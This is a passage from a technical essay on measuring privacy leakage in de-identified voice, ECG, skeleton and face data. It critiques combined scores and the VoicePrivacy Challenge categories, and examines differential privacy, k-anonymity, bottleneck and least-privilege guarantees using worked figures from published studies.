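B3, B4 and B5 all reach the 10% minimum EER. From best to worst, they rank B3, B5, B4 on word errors and the reverse on emotion recognition. B5 is second in both rankings, and neither reflects its higher EER, although it is the only one of the three to reach 20%. Still, the rule makes readers choose a privacy level before comparing usefulness, which a weighted average doesn't.

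A threshold also encourages entrants to aim just above it. In 2024, one team entered two versions of a system that differed only in a mixing weight, which was 0.9 for the 30% category and 0.8 for the 40% category. The second version reached 40.36%. Tomashenko and colleagues report that this team did not process the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker. Entrants process that data themselves, so a mistake can raise their privacy score.

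The categories also shift when the attacker improves, so a category means little without the date of the attacker. With the 2024 attacker, B4 and B5 both reached the 30% minimum, but with the 2026 attacker, B5 reaches 20% and B4 only 10%.

In the multilingual track, the organisers average the EER over four languages before applying the minimums. The baseline BM3 therefore reaches the 40% category even though its EER in English is only 22.69%. If no other entry reached 40%, BM3 would come first for emotion, although the emotion recogniser scores only 24.84% on its output, no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

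### One leakage figure for each risk

All of these forms treat leakage as one number. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) presents the clearest evidence against doing so, using simulated home robots. The robot's camera images stay on the device, and a route planner receives only a map of the free floor space. Xu and Ayday compared three versions of this map, one with exact coordinates, one with coordinates that omit the original position and scale, and one that records only which points connect.

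The attack models were trained on 80 simulated scenes, chosen using 20 more and tested on another 20. One attack matched a strongly distorted copy of a map to the right scene. The others inferred the type of room and whether it contained private objects, and the table gives their macro-F1.

| Map | Routes completed | Scene matched | Room type | Private objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact coordinates | 100% | 97.0% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
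| Normalised coordinates | 100% | 53.2% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Connections only | 100% | 78.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Uninformed baseline | – | 5.0% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The planner completed all 1,000 test routes with every map, and the average route length was the same, but the attacker could match almost all scenes with one map and about half with another. Removing more detail did not always reduce leakage, since the map with only connections leaked more than the one with normalised coordinates. That order reversed on 120 houses from a different generator, where leakage was 49.7% for connections only and 57.3% for normalised coordinates, although the confidence intervals overlap.

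A single leakage score can hide a rise in one kind of leakage, as a second task shows. To check for collisions, the robot sends the positions and sizes of obstacles, without names. Rounding these to one decimal place made it harder to infer what the objects were (the score fell from 0.70 to 0.56), but the type of room could still be inferred perfectly (1.00), and the score for private objects rose from 0.84 to 0.93. The average of the three scores fell from 0.85 to 0.83, which looks like a small improvement. With only 20 test scenes, the rise for private objects may be due to chance, but the average would also hide a real rise.

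Xu and Ayday keep the risks separate because combining them would require weights that depend on the application. I think this is right for recordings of people too, since a patient may care far more about a revealed illness than a revealed age group. Each risk also needs its own strong attack. Xu and Ayday checked their 33 pairings of an attack with a map or other output, and found that 26 used only part of the information the attacker would have. When the attack used the full map in exact coordinates, inference of private objects rose from 0.41 to 0.93.

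The scenes are simulated, and the attacker matched altered copies of the same map, not new recordings. The matching rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could recognise a home on another day, but the comparison between maps still holds for an attacker with this kind of access.

### Checking a combined score

Ki and colleagues use a combined score to choose the training objective for REAN, their ECG de-identifier. The score adds the mean leakage of identity, sex and age, the loss of diagnostic accuracy, and the percent distortion divided by 20, so lower is better. An unchanged signal scores 1.00 and REAN scores 0.28. A reader can test a published score like this by recomputing it with other weights and a stronger attacker.

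Distortion accounts for almost all of the 0.28 score (5.56 / 20 = 0.278). Leakage contributes nothing, because the attackers are frozen and their accuracy is below chance. Counting the sex classifier at the 85.8% accuracy it reaches when its predictions are reversed would alone raise the score to 0.53.

Attackers retrained fully on REAN's output reach accuracies of 0.886 for identity, 0.938 for sex and 0.840 for age. Rescaled between chance and the clear level, these accuracies give a mean leakage of 0.89 and a total score of 1.17. By the paper's formula, REAN does worse than leaving the signal alone. This assumes that the formula rescales leakage the same way, an assumption that reproduces six of the seven reported scores. The other versions in the comparison might also do worse against retrained attackers, so this doesn't show that Ki and colleagues chose the wrong objective.

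Dividing distortion by 20 also sets its weight. One extra percentage point of distortion adds 0.05, as much as 15 points of rescaled identity leakage or five points of lost diagnostic accuracy. That weight could suit a cardiologist who reads the waveform by eye, but distortion is a poor measure of privacy.

Scores that rescale each measure between the worst and best methods compared have a different weakness, which is that adding a method can change how the others rank. With retrained models and equal weights, such a score puts MIRAGE first among the three skeleton methods at 0.66, and the other two get 0.50 each. If PMR is added, which nobody would choose, DisentangledTMR overtakes MIRAGE by 0.76 to 0.69. PMR only extends the accuracy scale downwards, so that DisentangledTMR's 55.4% no longer counts as zero. Rescaling between chance and clear levels avoids this problem because those levels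 don't depend on which methods are compared.

*Say Something Else* (2026) compares ways of withholding private details in conversations, and combines privacy and usefulness in seven different ways to see whether the winner changes. Other papers could copy this check. Replacing details with substitutes came first in six of the seven. Removing the details came first only when privacy had 70% of the weight, and then by 0.002. The winner in that study hardly depends on the weights, but it does among the skeleton methods.

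### A template for a complete report

A complete report gives the operating points first and any combined score last. The table below lists what it should contain, with entries for MIRAGE filled in where Carr and colleagues' results provide them.

| Entry | What to state | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Recipient, task, and whether the user can retrain | Action recognition by a user who can retrain |
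| De-identifier | Version, strength, random choices, people in its training data | Full strength, no random choices, trained on the 40 test people |
| Attacker | Access, models tried, date | Has the software and labelled recordings; six retrained attackers, 2026 |
| Test data | People, recordings, gap between reference and test | 40 people, 18,932 recordings; mostly the same performances from another camera |
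| Chance and clear levels | For every measure | Identity 2.5% and 75.4%; actions 2.0% and 89.1% |
| Identity leakage | Strongest attacker, with the frozen result beside it | 49.3% strongest; 10.4% frozen SGN |
| Linking pairs of recordings | True-match rate at a low false-match rate | Not reported; a frozen verifier was right on 50.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50% |
| Most exposed person | Rate under the strongest attacker | Not reported; up to 43.9% under frozen attackers |
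| Other risks | One figure for each attribute | Not tested |
| Task accuracy | Best model available to the user | 83.9% retrained; 37.0% frozen |
| Unforeseen task | One task that played no part in tuning | Not tested |
| Uncertainty | Variation over people and over training runs | Standard deviation over five runs: 1.2 points for retrained SGN on identity, 0.3 on actions; none over people |
| Other settings | Every operating point, including poor ones | Other strengths and privacy weights, mostly from single runs |
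| Combined score, if any | Formula, and the weights at which the winner changes | Best of three when accuracy counts 4.0 to 5.0 times as much as leakage, with the strongest attackers and better task models |

The published version should keep the gaps, because a data holder who sees "not tested" knows what to measure before releasing anything. Carr and colleagues, for example, state that attribute inference is outside their study. If there is room for only one line, it should give the strongest attacker's result, the task accuracy available to the intended user, and the corresponding figures on the original data. For MIRAGE, that line would be "identity 49.3% (75.4% on original data), actions 83.9% (89.1%), for users who retrain".

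## What attacks cannot show, and what formal guarantees add

The strongest attacker that Carr and colleagues tried named the right person in 49.3% of MIRAGE's recordings, which gives a lower bound on the leakage. Even a chance-level score of 2.5% would not have given an upper bound, because a better attacker might exist. Carr and colleagues accordingly state that MIRAGE offers no provable bound.

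An upper bound on the identity left in the data requires a proof about the de-identifier that covers every attacker, including those nobody has built yet. Differential privacy limits how much the output can depend on the input, k-anonymity makes several people share one record, and a bottleneck limits how much information the output can hold. Each proof depends on assumptions that sensor recordings can easily violate.

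### What differential privacy promises

In its original form, differential privacy hides whether any one person's data is in a dataset. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US standards agency NIST, describe it as a promise that the outcome will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Training a de-identifier this way protects the people whose recordings trained it, but not the people whose recordings it later alters.

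Released recordings need the local form of differential privacy. A de-identifier A satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two recordings x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

Seeing the output can then multiply an attacker's odds between two suspects by at most e^ε. If N people are equally likely beforehand, it follows that no attacker can name the right one more often than

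e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1).

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Best accuracy, 2 candidates | Best accuracy, 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The lowest possible equal error rate (EER) is 100% minus the highest accuracy an attacker can achieve in choosing between two equally likely candidates, so ε = 1 guarantees an EER of at least 26.9%.

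Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that ε alone often overstates the risk, so an ε of 10 may protect people better than this table suggests. They report that deep-learning researchers commonly accept values up to about 10. For state-level results of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, the standard upper bound on an attacker's gain over guessing is more than 99 percentage points. Their bound, which uses the whole trade-off between false and missed matches that the noise permits, is 52 points. They also warn that a data holder can make a release look safe by assuming that the attacker has an unrealistically low chance of success before seeing the release.

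The guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. If ε is 0.1 for each recording and a patient has 30 recordings, the guarantee for the patient can weaken to ε = 3. This raises the upper limit on an attacker's chance of identifying the patient among 40 candidates from 2.8% to 34.0%. Near and Darais caution that two guarantees with the same ε cannot be compared directly if they protect different units.

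The formula also gives a lower bound on ε from an attack's accuracy. An accuracy of 49.3% among 40 people is impossible if ε is below about 3.6, so the attack on MIRAGE shows that its ε is at least that. This bound is correct but far too low, because MIRAGE has no finite ε. It always makes the same change to the same recording, and different recordings generally give different outputs.

The same ceiling applies to the task. If ε protects the whole skeleton recording, a model that chooses among 49 equally common actions can be right at most 5.4% of the time at ε = 1. Matching the 83.9% accuracy that users get from MIRAGE would take an ε of at least 5.5. At that value, the guarantee would allow an attacker to identify people up to 86.5% of the time, though an actual attacker might do much worse.

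### Protecting only the voice

Recent speech systems avoid this conflict by protecting the voice and leaving the words unchanged. Tsaprazlis and colleagues reduce each utterance to a transcript and a list of 2,048 numbers describing the voice. They then synthesise new speech from both, but their formal guarantee covers only the list.

The first method shortens any list whose length, as a vector, exceeds 18.5, so that no two voices are more than 37 apart, and then adds random noise to the list. The average length of the noise is 2,048 × 37 / ε. At ε = 1 this is about 76,000, or some 4,000 times the length of the longest voice vector. The synthesiser cannot handle such input. The EER stops changing with ε once ε is below about 2,600, probably because the synthesiser then produces generic speech for every speaker.

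Their second method replaces the voice with one from a public pool of 527 donors. It favours donors who resemble the speaker, and ε controls how strongly. At ε = 1, the most likely donor is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the least likely one. The measured EER stays at chance up to an ε of about 100.

The chance-level EER at ε = 100 is an ordinary attack result, from an attacker that never retrains, and not a guarantee. At that ε the odds can multiply by more than 10⁴³, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A data holder can choose ε = 1 instead. Across the whole range of ε, the word error rate stayed below 8%, and with donor voices emotion recognition hardly changed. Those comparisons may leave out any expression lost when the system rebuilt the speech from a transcript.

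The holder must also choose between a new donor for each utterance and one donor per speaker. With a new donor each time, the ε values add up over a person's utterances. With one donor per speaker, ε counts only once per person, but anyone can group that person's recordings, as in the first two VoicePrivacy Challenges. If the words in one recording revealed the speaker, the rest would be exposed too. The guarantee covers neither this risk nor an attacker who identifies people by their vocabulary.

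### Checking a guarantee with an attack

An attack can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one. If an attacker finds a share t of the true matches at a false-match rate f, then under the definition above ε must be at least ln(t/f). A system with ε = 1 can therefore allow at most 2.7% of matches at a false-match rate of 1%. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues compared recordings of the same sentence, their attacker found 20% to 30% of matches at a 1% false-match rate against the noise method with ε near 2,500. This implies that ε is at least 3, which is consistent with the stated value but is a very weak test of it.

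*DP-VOXLET* (Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compresses the voice vector, adds Gaussian noise and expands the result into a usable voice. The system satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, so telling two speakers apart is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, produced a number. The EER of any attacker is therefore at least Φ(−μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

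The table sets that floor beside the EER they measured with the semi-informed attacker of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge.

| μ | Claimed floor on EER | Floor if the noise is half what it should be | Measured EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
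| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

In the last three rows, the attacker does better than the guarantee allows. Ngong and colleagues compare their 41.2% favourably with the 2024 competition entries, but it is also evidence against their claim of a floor that holds for any possible adversary.

One likely cause is that the published algorithm adds too little noise. It limits each voice vector to length U and scales the noise to U, but two vectors pointing in opposite directions can be 2U apart. The third column corrects for this, but the measured EER is still too low in the last two rows, by 2.9 and 4.8 points. These gaps could be partly chance, since each result comes from a single run with few speakers.

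Part of the signal gets no noise, which is the other likely reason the EER rose by only 7 points when the noise became 20 times stronger. The proof assumes that the content of an utterance reveals nothing about the speaker. Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this assumption, but they judge from their results that the leak is minimal. If rhythm or accent passes through with the words, however, adding more noise to the voice will not hide it.

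Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final NIST guidelines in March 2025. NIST says they help readers judge claims such as a vendor's promise that re-identification will be impossible. The earlier draft says that differentially private software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and it recommends existing libraries. Near also co-authored DP-VOXLET, so expertise alone does not prevent such gaps. The draft adds that a leak of the raw data nullifies any guarantee, which applies to a clinic that keeps its original recordings.

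An evaluator given a claimed ε should check which part of the signal it covers and whether it applies to a recording or a person, then attack the complete system. In DP-VOXLET, an attack on the protected vector alone would have missed any leak through the content.

### Guarantees that lapse

Differential privacy can lapse when someone adapts a method to new data. Hanisch and colleagues tested three face de-identifiers with guarantees for grayscale images, which they adapted to colour, and they state that the guarantees no longer hold. If the software treats the red, green and blue values as three separate grayscale images, an ε of 2 for each can add up to 6 for the photograph. The best possible accuracy for an attacker choosing between two candidates then rises from 88.1% to 99.8%. One of the three de-identifiers, DP Snow, is the random pixel removal against which their retrained attacker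 exceeded 60%.

K-anonymity has a longer history of such failures. The face method k-Same replaces each photograph with the average of k similar faces. Since k people share one image, an attacker can name the right one at most one time in k. But *IdentityDP* (2021) points out that the proof assumes each person appears only once and the set of images is closed. According to *Fantômas*, adding images later or splitting the released set also breaks the guarantee.

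If Anna has ten photographs in the set and k is ten, the ten most similar faces may all be hers, and the supposedly anonymous average then clearly shows her face. If k is two and the method averages one of her photographs with Ben's and another with Carla's, anyone who knows that both averages show the same person can work out that it is Anna, the only person in both pairs.

Hanisch and colleagues had several photographs of each person, so they took the other faces from a separate background set of 200 people. This makes the method usable, but nobody else in the release shares Anna's image any more, and they note that the formal guarantee no longer holds. The method still did best of the ten they tested, but their retrained attacker identified the right person about 60% of the time among three randomly chosen people and 90% among three who were easy to tell apart. Guessing would be right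 33% of the time.

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a later method whose explicit bounds cover several images per person. The method uses reference models to set these bounds, so they may not hold against every attacker.

The one-record assumption is even harder to satisfy for heartbeats and movements, because one recording contains thousands of similar samples. A clinic would have to put each patient in a fixed group and release one shared signal for the group. With 40 patients in groups of ten, the identification rate could not exceed 10%. But an average of ten skeletons is useful for recognising actions only if all ten people do the same thing at the same time.

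### Limiting how much the release can hold

Šterns and colleagues name the information bottleneck as another source of built-in guarantees. A bottleneck keeps the information the task needs and restricts the rest. The simplest version limits the number of possible outputs. If a release can take only M values, no attacker can identify the right person among N equally likely people with probability greater than M/N.

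The gaze token in Vimalkanth and Mitra's audit takes 128 values, so among 10,000 users, no attacker could identify the right one from a single token more than 1.28% of the time. Two tokens have 16,384 possible combinations, which is more than the number of users, so the limit no longer applies. It also didn't apply to the 36 people in their test, because 128 is more than 36, and their attacker identified the right person from one token 38.1% of the time.

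Many bottlenecks limit the average amount of information instead, which is a much weaker guarantee. If a release carries one bit about identity on average, Fano's inequality still allows an attacker to identify people with about 16% accuracy among 1,000 people. A release with only two possible values, which also carries at most one bit, allows 0.2%. A limit on the average lets a release reveal a great deal about a few people and almost nothing about the others. If a neural network estimates the amount of information, the limit is no more certain than the estimate.

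### When the task gives people away

Some leakage follows from the task itself.

Anna limps in nine recordings out of ten, and Ben in one out of ten. If a physiotherapist can spot every limp in the released data, an attacker can tell Anna from Ben 90% of the time.

No de-identifier can lower that 90% without hiding some of the limps. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the correct task answer reveals by itself. They ask whether a release can be useful for a task without revealing anything more than this leakage.

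The theorem shows that data useful for a task must also reveal something beyond the task answer, provided that every label is possible for every input, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Usefulness is the task model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. An attacker with the data can then guess some attribute more accurately than from the task answer alone, by at least this ratio. For a balanced yes-or-no task with 80% accuracy, the ratio is 1.6. The theorem holds for any method of altering the data.

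One study used 13,143 face photographs with 12 labelled attributes, training a network to predict one attribute and then attacking its internal representation to recover the others. For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the gain on the task. When the network was trained to hide the attribute that leaked most, a different attribute became the worst leak.

The theorem leaves some room for de-identification, because it guarantees only that *some* attribute leaks, and that attribute need not be identity or anything else a person would mind revealing. If the recording fully determines the label, the data holder can release just the label and leak nothing more, but the theorem applies as soon as every possible label has even a tiny chance given the recording. The change is abrupt because the theorem measures leakage for the attribute that leaks most. Stadler and colleagues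 accept that limiting the attributes an attacker may target could give a better trade-off, though it would abandon the promise to reveal nothing beyond the label.

They also conclude that this approach cannot match the protection of differential privacy with less loss of accuracy. They prove that local differential privacy implies the least-privilege property, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a truthful yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit by their measure, but local differential privacy rules it out for any finite ε. The least-privilege property can therefore allow more accuracy than differential privacy, but its guarantee is weaker.

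An evaluator can estimate how much identity leakage is unavoidable by giving the attacker only the correct task labels. In the dataset behind the clinic example, the 40 volunteers performed the same list of actions, so the labels should reveal almost nothing about who performed them. Most of MIRAGE's 49.3% is therefore not needed to recognise actions. Real patients' actions would differ more, because their movements depend on their illnesses, and an attacker who knew their diagnoses could use correct action labels alone to help identify them.
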